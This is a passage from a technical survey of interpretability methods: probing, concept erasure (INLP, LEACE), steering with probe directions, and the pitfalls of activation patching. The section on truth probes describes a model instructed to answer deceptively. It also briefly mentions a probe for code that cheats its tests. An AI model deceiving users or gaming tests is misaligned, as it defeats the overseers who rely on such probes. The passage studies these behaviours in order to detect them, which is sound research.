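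Elazar and colleagues also removed properties from earlier layers and let the later layers run. With the words visible, a probe could predict the 12 tags with over 80 per cent accuracy at every layer, but removing the tag information did the most damage at layer 11, 41 points more than removing random directions. With the words masked, removal did the most damage around layer 3 and at layer 12, although probes could read the tags accurately only towards the last layers. In both settings, the layer where a property is easiest to read is a poor guide to where removing it matters.

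### Removing attention heads

Li and colleagues tried a cruder form of removal in their study of prompting as a probe. For each property, they searched for the 96 of GPT-2's 144 attention heads that best support the probe, removed them, and measured the remaining network's loss on ordinary text. The intact network's loss was 3.42. With 48 heads left, the probe predicted part of speech correctly 1.9 per cent of the time, well below the 12.58 per cent from always guessing the most frequent tag.

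| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Rise in loss after removing its heads |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 94.28 | 3.79 |
| Named entity | 93.81 | 4.22 |
| Whether two expressions refer to the same thing | 90.54 | 3.97 |
| Type of phrase | 86.66 | 3.75 |
| Role in an event, such as who did what | 85.46 | 3.62 |
| 96 random heads | not applicable | 3.52 |

Li and colleagues conclude, as Elazar and colleagues do, that probe accuracy does not reflect importance. The table supports this only weakly. The rankings by probe accuracy and by importance have a rank correlation of 0.7, and they differ only because part of speech ranks first for probe accuracy and third for importance. Removing random heads also causes most of the damage, which leaves between 0.10 and 0.70 to attribute to the chosen heads. Li and colleagues also warn that the discarded heads may carry information besides the property.

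### When removal takes something else

INLP assumes that the directions its classifier finds represent the property. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that this assumption can fail even when the property has its own features that predict it perfectly. Their proof covers classifiers that maximise the *margin*, the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest data point.

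Suppose an activation has two numbers, the first encoding a concept we want to remove and the second encoding what the network needs for its task. The activations (1,1) and (3,−1) have the concept, and (−1,−1) and (−3,1) do not. A linear classifier that uses only the first number classifies all four correctly with a margin of 1. One that weights both numbers equally is also correct on all four, with a margin of √2. The classifier with the largest margin therefore uses the second number, although this doesn't improve its accuracy. Projecting out its direction, (1,1), moves both (1,1) and (−1,−1) to (0,0), so the network can no longer distinguish them.

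Kumar and colleagues tested this on classifiers that could not have learned to use the concept, because it had the same value throughout their training data. Removing it should therefore do no harm. One classifier judged whether a sentence contradicts another, and the concept was the presence of negation words such as "never". INLP's repeated projections reduced this classifier to guessing unless the concept and the answer were uncorrelated in the data used for INLP. On two sets of tweets, accuracy fell below 60 per cent wherever there was a correlation.

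Stopping the removal early did not solve the problem. In an artificial task, a classifier had to detect number words, and the concept to be removed was sentence length. By the time the classifier's accuracy began to fall, changing a sentence's length shifted the predicted probability by about 25 points, more than before any removal. The first projections had mixed the features for number words and sentence length, and the classifier had come to depend on length.

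Kumar and colleagues say that amnesic probing would wrongly conclude that these classifiers used the concept. The control with random directions would not reveal the error, because removing directions that contain task features harms performance more than removing random ones, whether or not the network uses the concept. Restoring the labels is a better check, since labels cannot bring back unrelated features. But if the labels are correlated with the lost features, restoring them can hide part of the loss by compensating for it.

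### Erasing a concept with the smallest change

*LEACE* (2023) describes a method, least-squares concept erasure, that avoids much of this damage. It relies on a theorem that the best linear probe does no better than a constant guess if and only if the average activation is the same for every class. Equal averages are enough because a linear probe's average score over a class equals its score for the class's average activation, and with a convex loss such as cross-entropy, the average loss is at least the loss at the average score. If all the classes have the same average activation, the probe therefore can't do better than giving every activation the same prediction.

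LEACE makes the average activation the same for every label while changing the activations as little as possible, measured by mean squared distance. It rescales the activations so that their variance is equal in every direction, removes the directions correlated with the labels, and then undoes the rescaling. It doesn't require fitting classifiers repeatedly, and it removes at most k − 1 directions for k labels.

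The researchers repeated amnesic probing on BERT with 18 part-of-speech tags. INLP removed 360 directions in 20 rounds, yet a classifier could still predict the tags better than by always guessing the most frequent one. LEACE removed only 17 directions. INLP did the most damage at layer 6, while LEACE had only mild effects until layer 8 and its largest effect at layer 11. The peak at layer 6 may therefore have come from the extra directions INLP removed, not from the loss of part-of-speech information.

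LEACE's edits are small enough to apply at every layer in turn, so later layers can't restore what was removed from an earlier one. *LEACE* calls this *concept scrubbing* and reports its effect on language models in bits per byte of text, where lower is better.

| Model | No edit | Random directions | LEACE | SAL, an earlier method | Token frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
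| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Removing part-of-speech information hurt the models' predictions far more than removing random directions, which the paper presents as strong evidence that language models rely on that information. But the size of the effect depends on the removal method, and an experiment with SAL alone would have overestimated it. LEACE may still overestimate it in some models. After scrubbing, Pythia 12B predicted text worse than a model that uses only how common each token is. The simpler model has no information about the parts of speech in the context, so losing that information alone shouldn't make Pythia perform worse than the simpler model.

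### What the guarantee costs when properties are correlated

Even a perfect linear erasure has to change features that are correlated with the erased property. Take the sum network, Y = 2u + v, which reads u from site A and v from site B. Suppose each bit is 1 half the time and the two bits are equal on 80 per cent of inputs. The network doesn't use the copy of v at A, so removing it should not change the output. Applying LEACE to remove v from A gives these results.

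| Activation (u,v) at A | Share of inputs | Activation after erasing v | Y before | Y after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0.4 | (0.3, 0.5) | 0 | 0.6 |
| (0,1) | 0.1 | (−0.3, 0.5) | 1 | 0.4 |
| (1,0) | 0.1 | (1.3, 0.5) | 2 | 2.6 |
| (1,1) | 0.4 | (0.7, 0.5) | 3 | 2.4 |

Every output changes by 0.6, although the network never used v at A. The average of u is 0.8 when v is 1 and 0.2 when v is 0, so u predicts v. Any method that stops linear probes from predicting v must make these averages equal, which changes the number that the network reads as u. A researcher who measured only the output would conclude that the network uses v from A. If the bits were independent, LEACE would leave u unchanged and the output would not change. It is therefore better to fit the eraser on data in which the property is independent of everything else the network uses, if such data can be found.

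The same table shows how much information can remain after the edit. A first number of −0.3 or 0.7 means that v was 1, and 0.3 or 1.3 means that it was 0, so an MLP probe could recover v every time. A linear probe could do the same among inputs with u=1, since it only has to separate 0.7 from 1.3.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) distinguishes the overall guarantee from a stricter one that must hold separately for each value of the task label. It also notes that a linear score can still be informative, as measured by AUROC, when the averages are equal. In the table, the first number has an AUROC of 0.64 as a score for v, although no linear probe can use it to lower its cross-entropy. The paper describes a newer method, SPLINCE, that gives the same overall guarantee while preserving the activations' covariance with the task label. Since the guarantee is the same, SPLINCE would still have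 to change u in this example.

A gender bias experiment in *LEACE* may show the same kind of leak. The researchers removed gender from BERT's representations of short biographies and measured the gap in a profession classifier's accuracy between women and men. The gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084, but rose to 0.158 when they refitted the classifier to the edited representations.

### Completeness against collateral damage

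Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured both ways removal can fail. They define *completeness* as how thoroughly an edit changes the property it targets, and "selectivity" as how little it changes other properties. We call the second measure *preservation* here, because Hewitt and Liang use "selectivity" for something else.

They gave BERT sentences such as "the boy with the keys [MASK] the door", where it should prefer "locks" to "lock". The target property was the grammatical number (singular or plural) of the subject, "boy", and the other property was the number of the noun just before the gap, "keys". Separate *validation probes*, trained on data in which the two properties were independent, estimated each property before and after the edit.

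After a perfect removal, the validation probe should consider singular and plural equally likely. For a property with k values, Canby and colleagues define

completeness = 1 − k/(k−1) · TV

where TV, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probe's probabilities and equal ones. If the probe still gives "singular" a probability of 0.9, TV is 0.4 and completeness is 0.2. Preservation uses the same distance to compare the probe's probabilities for the other property before and after the edit. Canby and colleagues combine the two scores with a harmonic mean, which is low if either score is low.

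They compared removal with *counterfactual* edits, which replace the property's value with its opposite. The table gives each method's best combined score in BERT's final layer.

| Method | What it does | Completeness | Preservation | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | removes | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | removes | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| AlterRep | writes the opposite value, using INLP's classifiers | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
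| FGSM | writes the opposite value, using an MLP probe | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

Every edit damaged the other property once it was made strong enough. No method was reliable at every layer. AlterRep was best in the last three layers, and methods that use an MLP probe, like FGSM, were best in the first nine. INLP and RLACE had the lowest combined scores at nearly every layer.

INLP and AlterRep use the same classifiers, so they differ because of how they use them. Canby and colleagues suggest that the problem is deletion itself. Swapping "boy" for "boys" gives a real sentence with a plural subject, but no English sentence has a subject that is neither singular nor plural. An activation with number removed is therefore unlike any the validation probes have seen, so their predictions for it may be unreliable. For the same reason, we can't tell whether a drop in the network's performance comes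 from losing the property or from receiving an activation the network never learned to process. A low completeness score also doesn't prove that BERT could still use the subject's number.

These results come from one model, one task and two properties. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applies the same measures to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Pythia-70M, but its main comparison leaves out INLP and RLACE, so it doesn't show whether removal works better in those models.

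### When removal changes nothing

An edit can have no effect even when the network uses the property, because the property may survive in a form that the edit does not change. Suppose site A holds three numbers, (u, v, z), where u and v are independent fair bits and z is 1 if they differ and 0 otherwise. The network ignores the third number and computes its output from the first two, as Y = u XOR v. A linear probe predicts z perfectly from the third number. LEACE sets that number to 0.5 in every activation and leaves u and v alone, because neither bit by itself is correlated with z. The output stays the same, but a researcher who concluded that the network does not use z would be wrong, because the network computes z from u and v and outputs it.

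Later layers can also rebuild a removed property. When Elazar and colleagues removed the 12 part-of-speech tags from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on the following layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy. The edit left BERT's special tokens and any nonlinear information intact, and later layers could use these to rebuild the tags. Removing the tags from the upper layers lowered accuracy by 17 to 46 points. If removing a property from an early layer has no effect, the reason may therefore be that the network recovered it.

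Removing a property from a layer may have no effect because the network used that property only in earlier layers. Elazar and colleagues suggest this may explain why removing phrase-boundary information from the final layer had no effect. For masked words, removing that information from the middle layers did lower accuracy, and the drop for phrase endings was largest at layer 6.

A null result supports a firm conclusion in one case. If an edit turns two activations into the same vector, and neither activation's output changes in any context, the two must belong to the same causal class. In the original sum network, where the bits are independent, erasing v turns (1,0) and (1,1) into the same vector without changing the output, so both are in the class with u=1. This argument rarely applies to an edit that removes 17 directions from a language model, because most of each activation stays in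 place and two texts almost never end up with identical vectors.

### Information that models do not report

Some recent studies compare a probe's predictions with the model's answers to questions about itself. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo 3, an open language model with 32 billion parameters, nine numbered sentences. While the model processed them, they added the same vector to the activations of every word in one sentence, then asked the model which sentence they had altered. Guessing would be right 11.1 per cent of the time. On the same trials, a linear probe predicted the altered sentence from the activation at the last token before the model's answer.

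In the main test, they added the vector at layer 0, made it four times as long as a typical activation, and fitted the probe at layer 24. They also tested the released model with the vector added at layer 6.

| Stage of training | Layer where the vector was added | Probe accuracy | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 0 | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 0 | 99.1% | 89.6% |
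| Released base model | 6 | 83.1% | 37.7% |

After 8.4 billion tokens, well under 1 per cent of its pretraining, the model answered at chance, even though its activations held the answer in an easily readable form at the position where it had to respond. This does not show that the model could never use the information. A model that early in training may not understand the question, and the probe learned from 288 labelled trials while the model saw no examples. By the end of pretraining, the gap between the probe's accuracy and the model's had mostly closed for vectors added at layer 0 but remained large for those added at layer 6. A poor score in one setting therefore does not show that a model is generally unable to report a change to its activations.

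The probe's success is also weak evidence of what the model has learned. At the start of training, when the weights were random, the probe was right 37.2 per cent of the time, compared with 11.3 per cent when Rubin and colleagues shuffled its training labels. In a separate test with no question, they took three networks with random weights and altered one sentence by adding a vector eight times the typical length. A probe identified the altered sentence 31.5 per cent of the time just after the list, and 21.5 per cent after another 256 tokens. Blocking attention from the altered sentence to later positions removed the trace completely. Attention copies the disturbance forward whether or not the model has learned to use it, much as Ravichander and colleagues' networks kept the letter c.

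Rubin and colleagues neither removed nor patched the location information, and they say their results don't establish that the model's answers rely on the features the probe reads. The altered sentence clearly affects the released model's answer, since the model is right 89.6 per cent of the time and only the added vector indicates which sentence is correct. But the answer may depend on a different trace of that vector from the one the probe uses. Ma and Rui's study of rhyme is stronger evidence of unused information, because patching the newline in Llama-3.1-70B almost never changed the model's rhyme, even though a probe could read the rhyme there.

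Rubin and colleagues cite two related studies from 2026. Ferrara found that linear probes could recover information about an intervention when the models' own reports were unreliable. Tang and colleagues found that even accurate reports can depend on something correlated with the internal signal instead of the signal itself, and that training models on interventions reduces this dependence.

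## Why a probe's direction may not move the output

A linear probe's weights define a direction in activation space. Researchers often use that direction to *steer* a network, adding a multiple of it to the activation during a run to push the output one way. Sometimes the output barely changes, even when the probe predicts the property almost perfectly. The network may not use the property at that site. Even if it does, the direction that best predicts the property may not be the one that later layers respond to.

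### Reading directions and acting directions

A probe gives two activations the same score when w·a is the same for both. The effect of adding a small vector δ to the activation is also roughly a dot product: the output changes by about g·δ, where g is the gradient of the output at the site. The gradient lists how fast the output changes as each number in the activation changes.

A change δ to the activation leaves the probe's score unchanged if w·δ = 0, and leaves the output unchanged, to first order, if g·δ = 0. These are the same changes only if w and g are parallel. Otherwise, a change can affect the score without affecting the output, or the reverse. To first order, a push of length 1 along w changes the output by the length of g times the cosine of the angle between w and g, so the output stays the same if the angle is 90 degrees and decreases if it is larger. In a real network, g also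 depends on the text, so a push that works in one context may fail in another.

Correlated noise can make w and g point in different directions. Suppose a signal s and some unrelated noise n are each −1 or 1, and all four combinations are equally common. Site A holds the pair (s + n, n), and site B holds n. The network takes the first number at A and subtracts the number at B:

Y = (s + n) − n = s

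The best probe at A has weights (1,−1), because subtracting the second number from the first cancels the noise. The network cancels the noise with the copy at B and doesn't use the second number at A, so g is (1,0).

| Activation at A | Probe score | Y when one observes it | Y when one puts it in, B holds −1 | Y when one puts it in, B holds 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2,1) | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| (0,−1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
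| (0,1) | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| (−2,−1) | −1 | −1 | −1 | −3 |

The probe predicts the output perfectly and sorts the activations into two groups, the first two and the last two. The causal partition has three classes, because only the middle two activations have the same effect. The probe gives those two opposite scores. A probe restricted to the first number, the one that affects the output, would give them the same score and be right at most 75 per cent of the time.

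### A decoder's weights and the signal's pattern

Neuroscientists dealt with this problem before it came up in language models. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, discuss classifiers that predict a mental state from many measurement channels, such as electrodes on the scalp. Researchers commonly assumed that channels with large weights were closely related to that state, an assumption that could lead a surgeon to remove the wrong tissue. In one two-channel example, the first channel has a correlation of 0.83 with the state and the second only 0.04, yet the best linear classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first and reaches a correlation of 0.92. The second channel contains no information about the state by itself, but it helps to cancel the noise in the first.

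Haufe and colleagues therefore distinguish a *filter*, the weights that extract a signal from the data, from a *pattern*, the way the signal shows up in the data. For a single score, we can convert the filter into the pattern with

pattern = Cov(a, score) / Var(score)

Each entry of the pattern is the slope from regressing one number of the activation on the score. In our example the score equals s. The first number, s + n, rises by 1 for each unit of s, and the second number, n, does not depend on s. The pattern is therefore (1,0), although the weights are (1,−1). Haufe and colleagues prove that the pattern computed this way is the only one that leaves a remainder uncorrelated with the score.

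The pattern can also have the same direction as the *difference of class means*, the average activation with a property minus the average without it. This is true for the classifier that is optimal when both classes have Gaussian noise with the same covariance. Its weights are Σ⁻¹Δμ, where Δμ is the difference of means and Σ is the covariance within the classes. The total covariance is Σ plus a multiple of Δμ Δμᵀ. Multiplying it by the weights gives Δμ plus a multiple of Δμ, which is itself a multiple of Δμ.

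Mehrafarin and Konstas checked this on 150 probes that predict whether an activation from a model's written reasoning lets the model answer directly. They compared directions by cosine, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. The median cosine between the pattern and the difference of means was 0.99, but between the pattern and the weights it was 0.30 in LLaMA and 0.23 in Qwen. The weights also varied more when Mehrafarin and Konstas refitted a probe on different questions. The least similar pair of weight vectors had a median cosine of 0.82 in LLaMA and 0.84 in Qwen, compared with 0.99 for the patterns.

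The gap is sometimes smaller. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that the average cosine between a classifier's weights and the difference of means for compassion was 0.99 in a Llama model and 0.98 in a Qwen model. For honesty, it was 0.94 in Llama and 0.80 in Qwen. The paper attributes the lower value in Qwen to greater overlap between the two classes, which makes the classifier rotate its boundary to gain accuracy.

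A pattern shows how an activation expresses a property, not how later layers use it. In the sum network, where the bits u and v are independent, the pattern for v at site A is (0,1). The network doesn't use the copy of v at A, so adding any multiple of that pattern there leaves the output unchanged.

### Steering with the difference of means

If the later layers do respond to the property, there is a good reason to steer with the difference of means, Δμ. Suppose they compute g·a for some fixed g. Adding Δμ changes this by g·Δμ, which is the difference between the average values of g·a in the two classes. So, whatever g is, steering with Δμ has the average effect that the property has in ordinary activations.

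In the example, Δμ is (2,0). Adding it to an activation with s = −1 raises both the probe's score and the output by 2, as changing s to 1 would. Adding the probe's weights, (1,−1), also raises the score by 2 but raises the output by only 1. If the second number in A were the noise divided by ten, the probe would need the weights (1,−10), and adding enough of them to raise the score by 2 would raise the output by only about 0.02.

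The probe's direction can also be the better one. If the network ignored B and computed Y by subtracting the second number at A from the first, w and g would be the same. A push of length 1 would then change Y by 1.41 along the probe's direction and by 1 along Δμ. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) favours the mean of differences, based on an idealised case in which every pair of activations, with and without the property, differs by the same vector. Averaging the differences then recovers that vector exactly, while a classifier's weights may only approximate its direction. In the paper's illustration, the weights are also much shorter than the vector.

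How real networks behave is therefore an empirical question. Studies from 2023 and 2024 had compared a trained probe with the difference of means and found that the latter can steer better. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a whole range of directions between the two:

w_λ = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ, scaled to length 1

Adding λI adds λ to the variance of every number in the activation. When λ is small, w_λ avoids the noise as a good probe does, and as λ grows, it turns towards Δμ. In the example, w_λ is proportional to (1 + λ, −1). The table compares its margin as a probe with its effect on Y.

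| λ | Direction before scaling | Margin as a probe | Change in Y from a push of length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1,−1) | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 1 | (2,−1) | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| 3 | (4,−1) | 0.24 | 0.97 |
| No limit (Δμ) | (1,0) | 0 | 1.00 |

Sadeghi and Becker measured the same trade-off for truthfulness and sentiment in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. Stronger pushes also change predictions unrelated to the property, so they compared directions at strengths that changed the models' predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount.

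In all six combinations of model and property, the best probe had a λ close to the average variance within the classes and an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98. The difference of means, Δμ, scored only 0.60 to 0.89 as a probe. The best steering directions had a λ 10 to 316 times the average variance within the classes. At ten depths in each model, the best steering directions were at least as close to Δμ as the best probes in 59 of 60 cases.

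The size of the gap depended on the property. For truthfulness, the best probe had 21 to 64 per cent of the effect of Δμ. For sentiment, it steered about as well as Δμ, and an intermediate direction had 27 to 56 per cent more effect than Δμ. That gain disappeared in two of the models and shrank in the third when Sadeghi and Becker used matching texts for probing and steering. When they pushed the models towards a third property, "unknown", to make them decline questions, the probe's direction worked about as well as Δμ in two models. These results concern directions from the formula, so a probe trained by gradient descent may behave differently.

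The difference of means can also mislead, because it contains everything that differs on average between the classes. In the sum network with correlated bits, from the example of erasing v, u is on average 0.6 higher when v is 1 than when v is 0, so Δμ for v at site A is (0.6, 1). Adding it at A raises the output by 1.2, although the network never reads v there. The probe's weights for v are (0,1), and adding them leaves the output unchanged, as it should. An effect from adding Δμ may therefore come from a correlated property, so it helps to check which other properties differ between the two sets of texts.

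### The features behind a truth probe

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, compared what a probe detects with what changes the output in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They showed the model factual statements, instructed it to answer deceptively, and recorded whether it said "True" or "False". The probe, from Bürger and colleagues (2024), separated true from false statements at layer 20 with an AUROC of 0.98.

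They broke the activations down with a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that approximates each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, here of 16,384. Each direction is a *feature*, and an activation contains a feature d in some amount f. They ranked the features in two ways:

- **By the probe:** the size of w·d, which is how much the probe's score changes per unit of the feature.
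- **By the output:** the average size of the gradient of logit(True) − logit(False) with respect to f. By the chain rule, this gradient is g·d.

The second ranking is computed like the first, but with g in place of w. The two rankings shared 12 of their top 100 features, and the overlap stayed between 11 and 14 per cent for lists of 16 to 200 features. Chance would give 0.6 shared features in the top 100, so the rankings are related, but weakly.

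Next, they removed features from the activations and counted how often the model's answer flipped. Removing features that ranked high in both rankings flipped 13 per cent of answers with 16 features and 27 per cent with 54. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6 per cent, and removing random features flipped 1 per cent. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time.

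These figures partly reflect how Tiwari and colleagues chose the sets. A feature entered the shared set only if the output was sensitive to it, so we would expect removing it to affect the output more. The gap was also smaller when they ranked the features on half of the data and tested on the other half. In that test, removing the shared features flipped 12.2 per cent of answers, and removing the probe-only features flipped 8.5 per cent. But the comparison of sets of 16 features shows that sensitivity alone does not explain the result.

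| Features removed | Answers flipped | Relative change in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contributions to the probe's score | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Highest by the probe's weights | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest by output sensitivity | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Tiwari and colleagues chose the set in the first row without any information about the output, based on how much of each feature the activations contained and how well the feature matched the probe's weights. This set had more effect than the shared one, and only three of its features were among the 16 that best matched the weights. The main mistake was therefore looking at the weights alone. Haufe and colleagues' conversion corrects a similar mistake by combining the weights with the way the activations vary.

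Projecting the probe's direction out of the activations flipped 18.1 per cent of answers, so the direction as a whole did affect the output. The study therefore shows only that a feature's match with the weights is a poor guide to its effect, not that the model ignores what the probe reads. Nearly all the flips were from "True" to "False" (86 of 90 in one test), so the intervention biased the model toward answering "False" without making it more honest.

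Tiwari and colleagues rejected an ordinary logistic-regression probe for this analysis because its top features depended heavily on the penalty used in fitting. They also tried the method on a probe for code that cheats its tests, but the sparse autoencoder preserved only 26 per cent of that probe's score. Their main result comes from one model, one layer and one task.

### Steering at every stage of training

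In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) tested whether a probe's direction gains influence as a model trains. Xun used six Pythia models, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, each saved at eight points between training steps 1,000 and 143,000. For each model at each saved point, Xun trained logistic probes on four types of task, then added each probe's direction, scaled to length 1, to the activation at the same site. Xun measured how much the right answer's logit rose relative to its closest rival's and compared this with the effect of adding random vectors of the same length.

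The probes had an AUROC of at least 0.99 at step 1,000 in every model. Yet in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and step, the push had no detectable effect: its effect was within two standard deviations of those of random pushes. Of the five exceptions, four moved the answer the wrong way, all in the first 2,000 steps. The fifth moved it the right way, in the largest model at step 8,000, but that effect was gone by step 16,000. If no push had any real effect, we would still expect about two exceptions by chance.

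Xun interprets this as a delay between when a probe can read information and when that information affects the output. The early probe results are less surprising than they look, because a probe can read a property of the text before the model learns to use it.

Some part of each network must have used the variable despite the steering results, because the models' own answers came to depend on it during training. The AUROC of the model's answer score rose from 0.534 to 0.968 in the model with 2.8 billion parameters and from 0.524 to 0.909 in the largest, while the pushes remained ineffective. Xun pushed along the probe's weights at one site. Pushing along the difference of means, choosing a different site or patching the whole activation might have given another result.

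Xun's pushes may also have been too small. Sadeghi and Becker scaled their pushes to the length of the activation, but Xun's always had length 1. By the last step, the largest model's activations typically had a component of 2.16 along the probe's direction, so the push was less than half the size of that component. Xun reports flat results at every strength tested. But random pushes typically changed the answer score by about 0.03 in that model, and no push in the study changed it by more than 0.016, so the test could not have detected small effects in the larger models.

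Xun also divides the effect of the push by the size of that component, gets about 0.1 per cent in the large models, and concludes that the direction has less and less effect on the output. But the component grew 57-fold during training in the largest model while the push stayed the same, so the ratio would fall even if the network's sensitivity to the direction never changed. The study is a single-author preprint. Xun fixed the decision rules in advance and reports that neither of the two main hypotheses about when steering starts to work could be settled. A repeat on two sizes of another model, OLMo-2, gave similar but weaker results.

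### Must a network read what a probe can read?

*Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) gives a reason to expect reading and acting directions to be related. Parts of a transformer read the residual stream through linear maps, including the matrices attention heads use to copy information and the final step that converts the state into token scores. If a later component reads a property through such a map, it computes w·a for some fixed w. The property must then affect w·a in the same way in every context, so a linear probe should be able to find it.

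The same linearity makes the effect of steering at the final state predictable. Each token's score is a weighted sum of the state, so adding λd changes that score by λ times the dot product of d and the token's weights.

To test the effect of a linear final step, Saurez and colleagues trained a small transformer to divide numbers modulo 97 with an MLP in place of that step. The MLP reached about 95 per cent accuracy, but a linear probe on the same state reached only about 20 per cent. In some other runs, the network arranged the numbers in a regular structure and the linear probe succeeded. This suggests that a linear final step encourages networks to store information where a linear probe can find it.

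Researchers also compared the activation on a word such as "France" with activations on descriptions that don't name it, such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower". In four datasets, 86 to 98 per cent of the attention heads in LLaMA3-8B gave matching pairs more similar activations than mismatched ones. These tests measured similarity and classification, so they don't show how changing an activation affects the output.

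The theorem implies that if a later component reads a property linearly, a linear probe can read it too. Steering with a probe relies on the converse, that later components read whatever a linear probe can read. Saurez and colleagues count a property as communicated through the final step if *some* weighted sum of the token scores reveals it, whether or not the model uses that sum. In a model with about 50,000 tokens and only 4,000 numbers per activation, any probe's score ordinarily equals some weighted sum of the token scores, so nearly every linearly readable property would qualify.

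The proof also does not determine the steering direction. It splits each activation into a part that carries the property and a remainder that is perpendicular to w. In our noisy example, with w = (1,−1), the activation (2,1) splits into (1,0) + (1,1) or into (0.5,−0.5) + (1.5,1.5). Both remainders are perpendicular to w, so both splits qualify. The first suggests steering along the pattern and the second along the weights, but only the first matches what the network responds to. Saurez and colleagues also exclude properties that work through nonlinear steps, such as the step that sets which positions an attention head reads.

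The experiments support a weaker version of the claim, that readable directions are more likely than random ones to affect the output. Tiwari and colleagues' truth direction flipped 18 per cent of answers, and Sadeghi and Becker's best probes for truthfulness had at least a fifth of the effect of Δμ. Xun's null results are evidence against even this version, but weaker evidence because the pushes were small. The planned rhyme in Llama-3.1-70B is a clearer counterexample. Ma and Rui could read it at the newline, but replacing the entire activation there almost never transferred it. That patch changed every direction at once, so a poor choice of direction can't explain the result.

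## When patching gives the wrong classes

Researchers use patches to learn what a network does on ordinary runs, but a patch shows what the network does after it has been changed, which can be different. A patch can produce an effect that the activation never has on ordinary runs, hide one that it does have, or put the network in a state that no input produces.

### A direction that works only when patched

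Distributed alignment search (DAS) often replaces a single direction of an activation instead of the whole activation. For a direction v of length 1, the patched activation is

base + (v·source − v·base) v

It takes the source run's value along v and keeps the base run's values in all perpendicular directions. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that such a patch can change the output through a direction that plays no part in ordinary runs. In their example, a network reads a number x, stores it as h = (x, 0, x), and outputs

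Y = 2h₂ + h₃

On ordinary runs, the output Y equals x and comes from h₃. Changing h₁ has no effect on the output, so Makelov and colleagues call h₁ *causally disconnected*. Changing h₂ would affect the output, but h₂ is always 0, so they call it *dormant*. The table shows the results of patching from a run on x = 5, with h = (5,0,5), into a run on x = 1, with h = (1,0,1).

| What we replace | Patched state | Y |
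|---|---|---|
| h₁ | (5,0,1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1,0,1) | 1 |
| h₁ and h₂ | (5,0,1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (1,0,5) | 5 |
| The direction (0.71, 0.71, 0) | (3,2,1) | 5 |

In the last row, the two runs differ by 2.83 along the direction, and all of that difference comes from h₁, the disconnected number. Patching adds 2.83 times the direction, which raises both h₁ and h₂ by 2. The change in h₂, the dormant number, then affects the output.

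If we treat h₁ and h₂ as one site and patch both, every donor has the same effect, so there is one causal class. If we patch only the direction (0.71, 0.71, 0) at the same site, each value of x forms its own class. A search of this site for a direction that carries x would find one, even though the network gets x from h₃.

### The same effect in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues found a similar direction in GPT-2 small, using the sentences about John and Mary. Heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether to ignore the first or the second name, and later heads use this signal to copy the right one. The MLP in layer 8 lies between them, but earlier work found that it contributes little to the task. It maps its 3,072 hidden activations to 768 numbers in the residual stream, so at least 2,304 directions in its hidden layer are disconnected.

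They used DAS to find a direction that carries the position signal in the hidden layer, and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They then patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the names, and measured the percentage by which the right name's lead over the wrong one shrank. At 100 per cent the two names tie, and above that the wrong name leads.

| What they replaced | Lead removed | Answers that switched |
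|---|---|---|
| The MLP's whole hidden layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without the part that the main copying heads ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Removing the part of each direction that cannot affect the output by itself eliminates most of the MLP direction's effect but leaves most of the residual stream direction's effect. The test sentences used names, objects and templates that DAS had not seen, so the MLP direction did not depend on particular words. Makelov and colleagues also replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices and found a direction with an even stronger effect. Finding such a direction is therefore not evidence that the MLP learned anything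 about the position of names.

They expect to find such directions in most MLPs between two components that communicate through the residual stream. The MLP also reads the residual stream, so its hidden activations reflect the signal passing between them. Its output matrix can write in any direction of the residual stream, including the one that later components read. A patch that connects these activations to that direction can therefore change what later components read.

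This may also explain why Meng and colleagues could replace a fact by editing one MLP, even in layers where causal tracing does not locate the fact. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues closely reproduced these edits by intervening on a single direction. The intervention had almost no effect without the disconnected part of that direction. An edit can therefore create a new route to the answer instead of changing the one the model used.

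### The dispute over the word "illusion"

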